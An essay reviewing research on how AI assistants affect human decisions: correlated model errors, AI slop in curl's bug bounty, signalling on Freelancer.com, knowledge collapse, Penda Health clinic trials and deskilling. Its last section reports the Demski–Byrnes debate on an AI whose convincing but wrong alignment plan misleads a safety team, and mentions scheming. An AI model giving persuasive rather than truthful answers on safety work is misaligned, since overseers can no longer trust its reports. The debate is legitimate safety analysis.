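If voters follow the assistant more than a sixth of the time, its wrong answers push each voter's accuracy below one half, and a large group becomes about as accurate as the assistant. At 30 percent reliance, the assistant improves the group's accuracy only if it is right about 98 percent of the time. At 10 percent reliance, 91 percent is enough, because when the assistant is wrong, the voters who don't follow it can often outvote those who do.

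The example favours the crowd because the crowd is large and its members start out better than chance. A panel of three people who are each right 60 percent of the time reaches the right answer 65 percent of the time without the assistant, and 72 percent of the time if they rely as above on the assistant that is right 80 percent of the time. If 101 voters share a misconception and are each right only 40 percent of the time, the assistant raises the majority's accuracy from 2 to 76 percent.

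Real voters were also never independent. They read the same newspapers, just as doctors learn from the same textbooks. If voters followed the same columnist 30 percent of the time, and the columnist was right 80 percent of the time, the majority was already right 81 percent of the time, and replacing the columnist with an equally accurate AI assistant would not change that figure. The damage therefore depends on whether more people rely on the same AI than relied on each of the sources it replaces.

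### Whether a second model is a second opinion

People use assistants from several companies, which could make their errors somewhat more independent if the models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large sets of multiple-choice answers. They measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. Counting agreement on right answers too would have made accurate models look similar even if their mistakes differed.

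| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected if models picked wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| A leaderboard run by Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed somewhat more, and more accurate models also agreed more. On Helm, the estimates imply that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer on about 74 percent of the questions they both get wrong, even if they come from different companies. Better models therefore make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes are the same across models.

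Part of this agreement may have innocent explanations. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even independent test-takers would pick the same wrong answer more often than if they guessed at random. If the answer key contains errors, accurate models will also agree on answers it marks as wrong. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares.

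The same caution applies to forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose outcomes were known, and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Shared training data or similar feedback training could explain this. But a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Three forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any source. Comparing the models with people forecasting the same events would be more informative than the correlation alone.

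Agreement between two models is weaker evidence when they share mistakes, as an invented example shows. Two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. If they err independently and pick wrong options at random, they agree on about 65 answers, of which about 2 percent are wrong. If they are instead both wrong on 12 questions rather than 4, and pick the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, as on Helm, they agree on about 79 answers, of which 9 percent are wrong. Asking a second model still helps, since a single model is wrong 20 percent of the time, but someone who assumes independence will be much too confident when the two agree. Disagreement is still useful because it shows that at least one model is wrong.

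Asking one model to check another has the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

Organisations that use the same system can also harm one another. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with showing in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker separately and still reduce overall welfare. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. Random rankings would have left out about 0.3 percent. But all the firms were filling the same job, so perfect rankings would have been identical and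 left out 75 percent. The 20 percent figure is therefore evidence that the models agree, but it doesn't show that they rejected people unfairly.

### When polish stops showing effort

AI text can worsen decisions even if nobody believes anything false. A tailored job application used to take time, so an employer could treat it as a sign that the applicant had read the advertisement and cared about the work. Economists call this a costly signal, and it is informative only if good candidates find it easier or more worthwhile to produce than weak ones do. If anyone can get a tailored letter in seconds, employers may be unable to use it to distinguish good candidates from weak ones, even when the letter is accurate.

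In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers send a short proposal and a price. They compared the periods before and after ChatGPT's release, using about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted its job post, and measured effort by the time between opening the post and applying.

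Before ChatGPT's release, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation more to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering their price by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Tailored proposals reflected more effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After the release, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the workers they hired would finish the job. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63.

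These measurements don't show whether employers ended up with worse workers. To estimate that, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from the earlier data and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Wages fell by 5 percent. Employers lost almost nothing, because lower wages made up for weaker workers. Able workers bore most of the loss.

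The simulation isolates the loss of the signal by holding everything else fixed, including any help AI gives in doing the job. In the actual data, the job completion rate after ChatGPT's release was 99 percent of its earlier level. Either hiring didn't get much worse, or it did and AI coding tools helped weaker workers finish anyway. Completion is also a crude measure, since a finished job can still be done badly.

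### The cost of checking

Fluent junk also takes much longer to refute than to produce. *Slopaganda* (Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard, 2025) cites Brandolini's law, which began as a joke on Twitter and holds that refuting bullshit takes ten times as much energy as producing it. The best-documented case comes from curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices.

The curl project paid rewards for reports of security flaws. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about 20 percent of that year's reports were AI slop and only about 5 percent described a genuine vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four people for between 30 minutes and three hours, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. With 20 reports for every genuine flaw, that is 30 to 240 hours per flaw, and some of Stenberg's colleagues had only about three hours a week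 for the project. In earlier years, more than 15 percent of reports had been genuine, so the same work would have found at least three times as many flaws. Most of the false reports weren't recognisably AI-generated, though Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of the people who wrote them.

The maintainers generally saw through these reports, so the slop took up their time without leading them to a wrong conclusion. But lost time can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a team can check 10 reports a week. If 10 arrive, two of them genuine, the team finds both. If 40 arrive in no particular order, still with two genuine, the team checks only 10 and on average misses 1.5 of the genuine ones. The software is then less safe, even though nobody believed a false report. Stenberg doesn't describe any such miss at curl, where the team worked longer hours instead.

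AI can even spoil a report that started with a real observation. The programmer Armin Ronacher, whom Willison quoted in May 2026, complained that people who notice a genuine problem have AI rewrite their report into confident and usually inaccurate guesses about the cause. He would rather get the command the person ran, what they expected, what happened, and the exact error.

### Filters, fees and reputation

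People who receive slop can change their rules, so a burden measured in one year may not last, but at curl several obvious remedies failed. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting it. Stenberg banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, lowered the reputation of people who sent bad ones, but this mattered only to people who had a reputation to lose.

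A refundable fee should work better in principle. Curl had paid just over $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities, or about $1,100 each. Someone whose reports each have a 5 percent chance of being genuine can expect to earn $55 per report for a few minutes' work. If curl required a $100 deposit and returned it only for genuine reports, that person would lose an average of $95 in deposits per report, which is more than the $55 they would gain. An expert with a 50 percent chance would still expect to gain $550 and lose $50. Stenberg decided against fees because international payments are a nuisance and a charge would be unwelcoming in an open project. Fees would also do less to deter people who sincerely believe what the AI told them, since they expect to get the deposit back.

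Instead, curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg reported in April that the slop had gone and that reports had become better and more numerous since March. AI tools for finding flaws were improving at the same time, so the end of the rewards may not account for all of this. In particular, it doesn't easily explain the rise in good reports. The team was soon struggling with the number of genuine problems and stopped accepting reports for all of July. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes the break as possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

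The curl case is therefore decent evidence that a burden of slop can be temporary. But filters have drawbacks too, since the rewards had attracted skilled researchers and a closed intake shuts out true reports along with false ones. Using reputation to hire has a similar drawback. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the characteristics employers could see on Freelancer.com, including past ratings, explained only about 3 percent of the differences in workers' ability. An employer who relied on ratings instead of proposals would lose most of the information about ability and make it harder for newcomers to get a first job. A short paid trial would be more informative, but the employer would have to pay for each one.

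### Whether people stop adding to shared knowledge

Votes and filters both rely on some people already knowing something. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model mathematically what happens if AI gives people less reason to learn. In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who works through a hard case learns about the patient and also adds a little to medical knowledge. The patient's recovery rewards her for learning about the case, but most of the benefit of adding to medical knowledge goes to others, so she doesn't take it into account.

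AI in the model gives advice about the particular case. People then make less effort of their own, which is sensible for each of them, but the flow of new general knowledge shrinks. The stock of general knowledge, X, changes from one period to the next according to

X(next) = 1 / (Σ² + 1 / (X + new knowledge))

where Σ² measures how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. For instance, with Σ² = 0.1 and a stock of 5, new knowledge worth 5 per period keeps the stock at exactly 5. If people stop contributing, it falls to 3.3, then 2.5, then 2. Because people also learn less from a case when they have less general knowledge to interpret it with, a falling stock discourages effort further. If AI advice is accurate enough and effort responds strongly enough, general knowledge eventually disappears. Case-specific advice then becomes worthless too, since the model assumes that it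 has no value on its own.

Whether knowledge collapses in the model depends on how sharply people reduce their effort when the reward for it falls. The cost of effort e is e^α / α, and a state of zero knowledge can be stable only if α is below 1.25. With α that low, a 10 percent fall in the reward near that state makes people reduce their effort by more than a third. With α = 2, they would reduce it by about 10 percent, and knowledge would decline without collapsing. Nobody knows which case is closer to reality. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, call this responsiveness the model's pivotal unknown and note that professional norms, curiosity or obligations could keep people making an effort even when AI makes it less necessary.

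Other assumptions also favour collapse. The basic version assumes that AI contributes no general knowledge. In an extension where AI produces some by itself, the stock settles at a low level instead of zero. *Your LLM needs a grandmother* objects that the model has identical cohorts who never overlap, so no older generation can pass on what it knows.

The most direct evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024), which found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release. This fits the model, but programmers may have moved the same reasoning to private chats and company wikis. They may also have used the time they saved to solve harder problems, a possibility the model leaves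 out.

In this model, more accurate AI advice makes society worse off past a certain point, and somewhat vaguer advice would protect learning. The model therefore gives little support to the claim that low quality harms decisions. It also assumes that users know how accurate their AI is, so it leaves out a worse case. If people trust a mediocre assistant as much as Shaw and Nave's participants did, they might give up their own effort without getting good advice in return.

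According to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), Andrew Peterson (2025) uses "knowledge collapse" in another sense, to mean a gradual narrowing of the information available to people. This could happen even while people study as hard as ever, if a few models keep repeating the same common views and leaving out rare ones.

### A shared source that is usually right

A shared source spreads correct beliefs as fast as false ones, and a correction can also reach everyone at once. When Google upgraded the model behind its search summaries, the summaries did better in Oumi's test, and users benefited without doing anything. Correcting a misconception that millions of people picked up separately would take far longer. This advantage holds as long as somebody outside the system can still tell what needs correcting.

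That becomes harder if the source learns from the people it has already influenced. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who each start with one independent piece of evidence and then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of the people they listen to. The most accurate belief they could reach is the plain average of all the original evidence. In the model, an AI system collects their beliefs, combines them and feeds the result back to everyone.

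If the AI system updates quickly, it mostly learns from beliefs it has just shaped, and it counts the largest group's views repeatedly. No choice of training data then reliably improves on having no AI across the range of societies considered, though some choices do if the system updates slowly. Separate systems for separate topics or communities reliably help, even when they update quickly, and replacing them with one global system makes beliefs about at least one topic less accurate.

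But the AI in this model gets all its information from the population. An assistant trained on the medical literature can give a village evidence that nobody there had. The model leaves out this benefit, which is the main reason to consult an assistant. The result is most relevant to questions where an assistant has little information beyond what people are currently saying, such as those about a breaking news story or a new drug that few doctors have tried.

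## How the harm compares with the gains from accurate AI

Whether an assistant leaves people better or worse off depends first of all on how often it is right. Suppose people answer a share b of questions correctly without AI, a share r when they have access to an AI that gives the right answer, and a share w when it gives a wrong one. If the AI is right with probability a, their average accuracy is

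a × r + (1 − a) × w

This is higher than b only if

a > (b − w) / (r − w)

The fraction on the right is the break-even accuracy. Its numerator is the loss from wrong advice, and its denominator is that loss plus the gain from right advice.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants were correct 45.8 percent of the time alone, 71.0 percent with right advice and 31.5 percent with wrong advice. The break-even accuracy, at which access to the assistant leaves average accuracy unchanged, is therefore (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5), or about 36 percent. Their assistant was right about half the time, well above break-even, so access to it raised average accuracy by about 5 points.

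An assistant that is right 36 percent of the time is worse at these puzzles than the people using it, so it may seem odd that it would do them no harm on average. But people don't have to accept every answer. A friend who is worse at crosswords than you are can still help, because you can often see that a bad suggestion doesn't fit. If right advice rescues a share f of the answers people would have got wrong, and wrong advice spoils a share g of the answers they would have got right, the break-even accuracy becomes

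g × b / (g × b + f × (1 − b))

In the experiment, f was about 46 percent and g about 31 percent, assuming that right advice never misled anyone and wrong advice never helped. If f and g were equal, the break-even accuracy would equal b. An AI that is more accurate than its users therefore helps them on average unless its wrong advice sways them more than its right advice does. That condition is demanding because training would have to make wrong answers more persuasive than right ones, not just more persuasive than before.

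People who do well alone need a better assistant, as the third experiment shows.

| Participants | Correct alone | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

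People given incentives and feedback solved 63.3 percent of the puzzles with an assistant that was right half the time and 64.2 percent without it, which is essentially no difference. Among people without incentives and feedback, the assistant raised accuracy from 42.4 to 49.6 percent. The thresholds for the third experiment are rough because each person solved only one puzzle alone.

### What break-even accuracy leaves out

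The formula treats every mistake as equally costly. Suppose each correct answer lost to wrong advice costs k times as much as each correct answer gained from right advice is worth. Access is then worthwhile only if

a > k(b − w) / [(r − b) + k(b − w)]

With k = 3 and the figures from the first experiment, the threshold rises from 36 to 63 percent, so the assistant that is right half the time does more harm than good. With k = 10, the threshold is 85 percent. Medical errors often differ this much in severity. Someone who goes to hospital unnecessarily may lose a day, while someone who wrongly stays at home may die.

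The formula leaves out confidence too. At the break-even accuracy, people with the assistant would be right as often as people without it, but if their confidence rose as it did in the first experiment, they would feel about 12 points more confident. In the third experiment, where participants rated their confidence after each puzzle, they were about as confident when the assistant was wrong as when it was right. The formula also treats "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, although it usually does less harm.

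People's reliance on an assistant also depends on its accuracy. Shaw and Nave measured r and w with an assistant that was wrong half the time. People would probably trust a more reliable one more, so w would fall. They may then carry this trust over to questions it often gets wrong. If it is right only 30 percent of the time on some specialised topic, people who copy its answers will score 30 percent, when they might have scored 45 percent alone.

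The harm also depends on which questions the AI gets wrong. Shaw and Nave chose these at random, but a real model's mistakes follow some pattern. Mistakes do little harm if they are mostly on questions people would have gotten wrong anyway. They can do more harm on subjects people know well, such as the layout of their own town, because more people would have answered correctly without the AI.

### Decision support in clinics

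The best evidence that AI reduces errors in real decisions comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi that handles more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda built AI Consult into its electronic records. The tool uses GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes in the background as the clinician writes them. It shows a green tick if it finds nothing wrong, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red alert for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but makes every decision.

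*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who had the tool with colleagues who didn't, across 39,849 visits in early 2025. Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, reviewed the records of 5,666 visits. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made fewer errors of every kind.

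| Kind of error | Relative reduction | Visits with the tool per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11 |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 percent of visits, and treatment errors from about 57 to 49 percent. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would be about 22,000 fewer visits with a diagnostic error and 29,000 fewer with a treatment error.

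The evidence has some weaknesses. When two physicians reviewed the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (Fleiss' kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). This disagreement probably obscures a real difference between the groups rather than creating a false one. The bigger concern is that reviewers saw only the records. The tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, also funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several of the researchers worked there.

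The tool also helped much less at first. In the first month, treatment errors were only about 4 percent lower among clinicians who had it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many clinicians were leaving red alerts unresolved. Penda then coached them, recruited enthusiastic colleagues to explain the tool, and showed each clinician how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 percent, while it stayed at about 40 percent among clinicians without the tool, for whom the software ran without showing alerts.

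A later randomized trial tested whether AI Consult, again running GPT-4o, improved patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. About half of the officers had the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which experts judged to have occurred in 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others.

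After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77, but the 95 percent confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 included 1, which means no effect. The adjustment probably matters because the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23 percent of the AI group and 9 percent of the other patients. In absolute terms, the result is compatible with a range from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

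In a review of 2,000 records, clinicians with the tool had 74 percent higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 71 percent higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. But the trial found no clear difference in whether patients with a fever received antibiotics correctly, or in how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition. The tool may have improved care in ways that 14 days of follow-up couldn't show, since only about 2 percent of patients had a treatment failure.

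Michigan Public (2026) describes a case that such a follow-up might easily miss. A Penda clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits the tool and says that on any other day she would have missed the sign and sent the child home. This is one clinician's account, but a missed heart defect could take much longer than two weeks to cause obvious problems.

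Over-reliance was not the main problem in these clinics. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and judged 92 percent at least mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of cases, followed it partly in 57 percent and ignored it in 23 percent. The experts judged 72 percent of these responses clinically unjustified.

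People solving puzzles with a chatbot behaved quite differently, and the timing of the advice may explain much of the difference. Someone who asks a chatbot about a puzzle may not have an answer yet. A clinician who sees a red alert has already written something down and may have explained the plan to the patient, which makes it awkward to change course. Showing advice at this stage therefore limits both the harm it does when wrong and the good it does when right.

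Gains can be much larger when people start from a low baseline. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial with 68 students, in which 77.5 percent of top diagnoses were correct with a language model and 32.4 percent without one. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85 percent of the students with the model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did. Wrong advice can do little harm when almost everyone would have been wrong without it. A student working through a prepared case has an easier task than a doctor seeing patients, though, because someone has already picked out the relevant facts.

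### When patients have to describe the problem themselves

A model that can give the right answer may still not help someone who doesn't know what information to give it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked what they would do if this happened at home, with options ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants also listed the conditions they had considered. Three physicians had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

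In the study by Bean and colleagues, participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or were in a control group that used any source they liked. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time. But people using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 percent of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2 percent of the time. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

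The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out why. According to Nature Asia (2026), people often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect answers. It would be unfair to blame all of this on careless users, because a patient with a headache may not know that a stiff neck matters, and a good doctor would ask about it.

This result shows that a model's exam score is a poor guide to the value of a in the break-even formula, because a depends on how often the model is right given what users actually type. A right answer also adds nothing if the user doesn't pick it out of a long reply, because r is then no higher than b.

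GPT-4o was one of the models in this study and also powered AI Consult. At Penda, a trained clinician recorded the symptoms, vital signs and examination findings, and the model's instructions included Kenyan guidelines. The difference in results therefore probably has more to do with how the model was used than with its medical knowledge. However, the study's participants weren't ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully or be too frightened to describe it well. Newer models may also be better at asking for missing details.

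### Correcting false beliefs

People can also use AI to correct mistakes they have already made. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to explain why, then had GPT-4 Turbo respond to their specific reasons. A comparison group talked to the same model about something unrelated. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intervention reduced belief by 22 percent and describes the reduction as durable. It also cites a follow-up in which the effect disappeared when the chatbot tried to persuade people without presenting counterevidence. The counterevidence therefore seems to have caused the reduction, although a chatbot might also be able to promote a false theory with invented facts.

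Rani and colleagues adapted the method to news. They showed 67 people headlines with images, some real and some fabricated by AI, and asked which were real. GPT-4o, with access to Google Search, then discussed each item with them for up to nine rounds, and the participants judged it again. Accuracy rose by 21.3 percentage points on average. Participants changed their answer in 81 percent of the conversations where they had first been wrong, and kept it in 99 percent of those where they had first been right. The study had no separate comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from judging the items a second time.

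The researchers had tested the AI on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong, so it argued for the right answer on every item they used. The 21-point gain therefore measures the effect of correct advice, not what people would gain from the system as it stood. If all 55 items had been kept, correct advice on 49 of them would have raised average accuracy by about 19 points. On the other six, the AI could at worst have talked everyone out of a correct answer, which would have lowered average accuracy by about 11 points. Even then, access would have helped by about 8 points on average, at least with items like these.

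### Skills that fade when the advice is good

Accurate advice can also do harm if people who rely on it get worse at working without it, which researchers usually call deskilling. Unlike the harm of following a wrong answer, deskilling won't necessarily decrease as the AI becomes more accurate, since people then have even less reason to practise.

Rani and colleagues tested for deskilling by bringing the same people back over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged some items alone, discussed them with the AI, and then judged new items alone. Accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the final week than in the first, and nearly all of the decline was on fabricated news.

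The items that people judged at the start of each session are a better measure of lasting skill, because nobody had used the AI yet that day. Accuracy on those items fell by 6.8 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. This range is compatible with a serious loss of skill or none. Much of the larger decline may have come from tiredness or a temporary habit of relying on the AI, and the researchers also consider this possible.

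The study also had no group that did the same tasks for four weeks without AI. People can get bored with judging headlines, so participants might have done badly in the third session even without AI. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 who failed attention checks. The study is therefore decent evidence that accurate help didn't teach people to spot fake news, but weak evidence that it made them worse.

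The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations that 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before the change and in 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

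The study measured an outcome that matters to real patients, so it is stronger evidence than a test with headlines. But it did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a seasonal difference or a change in the kind of patients examined without AI could also explain the result. Three months is too short to show whether the decline continues or doctors recover with practice.

According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, several randomized trials found that doctors detect more adenomas when they use AI, especially very small ones. Nobody knows yet whether this prevents deaths, and doctors also remove 39 percent more hyperplastic polyps with AI, though these removals may often be unnecessary. If the 6-point loss without AI were real and AI raised detection by, say, 8 points above the original level, a hospital's overall detection rate would still be higher than before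 as long as it used AI in more than 43 percent of examinations (6 / 14). Deskilling is thus mainly a problem where the tool is often unavailable, for instance because a doctor moves to a hospital that can't afford it, but also when the tool is wrong and somebody has to notice.

Some tools may instead teach their users. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on their own, though the study covered only six doctors. At Penda, the share of visits in which some part of the record came up red on its first check fell from 45 to 35 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed between 45 and 50 percent among those without it. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes. That may well be right, but the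 clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid alerts, and nobody tested them with the tool switched off.

A tool that comments on a finished decision plausibly teaches more than one that supplies the answer, because the person has to think first and then sees what was wrong. There is a hint of this in the news study, where people tended to detect fake news better on their own after conversations in which the AI asked guiding questions. But Rani and colleagues tested many conversational strategies, so one or two such correlations could easily arise by chance.

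### Why there is no single net figure

The gains and harms are hard to compare because researchers have measured them in different ways. The evidence of harm comes mostly from experiments that planted wrong answers, often far more than people would meet in ordinary use. Applying the harm from the puzzle experiments to everyone who uses AI would therefore be far too pessimistic. It would also be far too optimistic to expect Penda's gains everywhere, because Penda spent months adjusting its software and coaching its staff.

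Both kinds of study provide little evidence about the most serious outcomes. Even the Penda trial, which involved real illness, recorded only 33 hospital admissions and deaths, too few to reveal a modest effect. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting one would take more than 100,000 patients.

The evidence of benefit is strongest where AI reaches the fewest people. AI Consult works inside one clinic network, with trained staff who can overrule it. Chatbots and search summaries reach far more people, most of whom have no such training, and in the closest test of that situation the models didn't help. AI Consult could reach more people, since it cost only about 4 cents per patient to run, which other clinics could afford. Those clinics would also need good records and someone to persuade clinicians to read the alerts.

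Depending on which mistakes can be reversed, either the harms or the gains may matter more. Someone who believes a false headline can learn the truth the next day, while a patient who ignores a serious symptom may not get a second chance. Mistakes that AI prevents can also be irreversible, such as sending home a child with a heart defect. People in the news study seem to have recovered at least some of their lost skill between sessions, but a profession that stops training people to work without AI could need years to rebuild that skill.

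In principle, one could calculate the net effect by adding up all the ways people use AI:

net effect = Σ n × [a × (r − b) × G − (1 − a) × (b − w) × C]

A few serious uses can determine whether the total gains from AI exceed the harm. Suppose AI saves people an average of 10 cents on each of a million everyday questions, for a gain of $100,000, and costs them an average of $150 on each of 1,000 serious decisions, for a loss of $150,000. The net effect is a loss of $50,000. If the average loss on the serious decisions were $50, the net effect would be a gain of $50,000. For most uses of AI, nobody knows the number of decisions, the value of each correct answer gained or the harm from each correct answer lost. Even if people knew everything else, they would disagree about how much saved time makes up for one missed cancer.

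Estimating the net effect is much more feasible for one kind of decision in one place. Penda's trial comes close, with a range from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

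## Whether sloppy AI is just weak AI

A comparison of harms and gains treats an assistant's accuracy as fixed, but models keep improving. If slop is simply what weak models produce, it should matter less with each generation and needs no special remedy. Abram Demski and Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, disagreed mainly about whether this is true when they debated on the forum LessWrong in February 2025. The decision they had in mind was whether an AI developer has made a future system safe enough to build.

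### A plan that looks right and fails

Demski started from a scenario by John Wentworth, who also works on AI safety. A laboratory develops an AI that greatly speeds up research, and its safety team asks it how to align a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. The AI produces a plan that looks fine at first glance but doesn't work. The team can't test the plan on a superintelligence without taking the risk it wants to avoid, and all its experience is with weaker systems. So the laboratory adopts the plan, uses the AI to build more powerful AI, and discovers the mistake too late or not at all.

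The AI that wrote the plan can mislead the team by being wrong in a way they find convincing, even if it isn't scheming (secretly working against its developers).

Demski's case for taking this scenario seriously comes down to four claims:

1. Current training brings out convincingness ahead of truthfulness, so when the two conflict, models tend to produce the convincing answer.
2. Models do well on tasks where people can quickly test the results, and get abruptly worse beyond them. Demski compares the drop to a cliff.
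3. People try a model on easy cases and assume it is about as good at the rest.
4. Developers may therefore accept safety measures that don't work.

The experiments on human feedback bear on the claim about training. For the claim that people extrapolate, Demski offers an anecdote about a developer who tried a tool that builds a whole application from a short description. After a few simple examples, the developer called it magic. Within hours he had lost most of his enthusiasm and concluded that the tool's makers had optimised it for the examples people try first. Demski expects later tools to stay impressive for days or weeks before anyone notices the same fault. One anecdote is weak evidence, and this developer did correct himself. But he could only because he kept using the tool and saw it fail, which the safety team in the scenario can't do.

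What Demski wants instead is coherence, which he describes by four properties:

- Robust values: what a model knows about human morality also affects its behaviour in seemingly unrelated work, such as programming.
- Propagation of beliefs: a fact that the model can state in one context is available to it in every other context where it matters.
- Reasons over rationalizations: the model corrects its mistakes instead of defending them, and prefers a valid step in a proof to reaching the expected conclusion.
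- Knowing its limits: the model can tell what it knows from what it doesn't, and applies this to the question at hand.

A model with these properties might still be unable to align a superintelligence, but the team would be much more likely to learn this from its output. Demski hasn't worked out how to build such a model, but he thinks developers could plausibly borrow ideas from logical induction, a mathematical theory of how to assign probabilities to statements nobody has yet proved or refuted.

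### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes replied that "AI that produces slop" is almost a synonym for "AI that doesn't work very well", whereas Demski treats slop and power as if they could vary separately. Byrnes would rewrite Demski's contrast to say that more powerful AI, if aligned, helps everybody make fewer mistakes, while less powerful AI convinces people to make more of them.

He also found the scenario inconsistent, because an AI able to wipe out humanity would not be producing slop. And if the AI's safety ideas only sound good, the same should be true of its ideas for improving AI, so the laboratory would never build a superintelligence.

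Demski replied to the last point that two different systems are involved. In this scenario, the sloppy AI persuades people to adopt bad safety measures, development continues for a couple more cycles, and a more capable successor does the damage.

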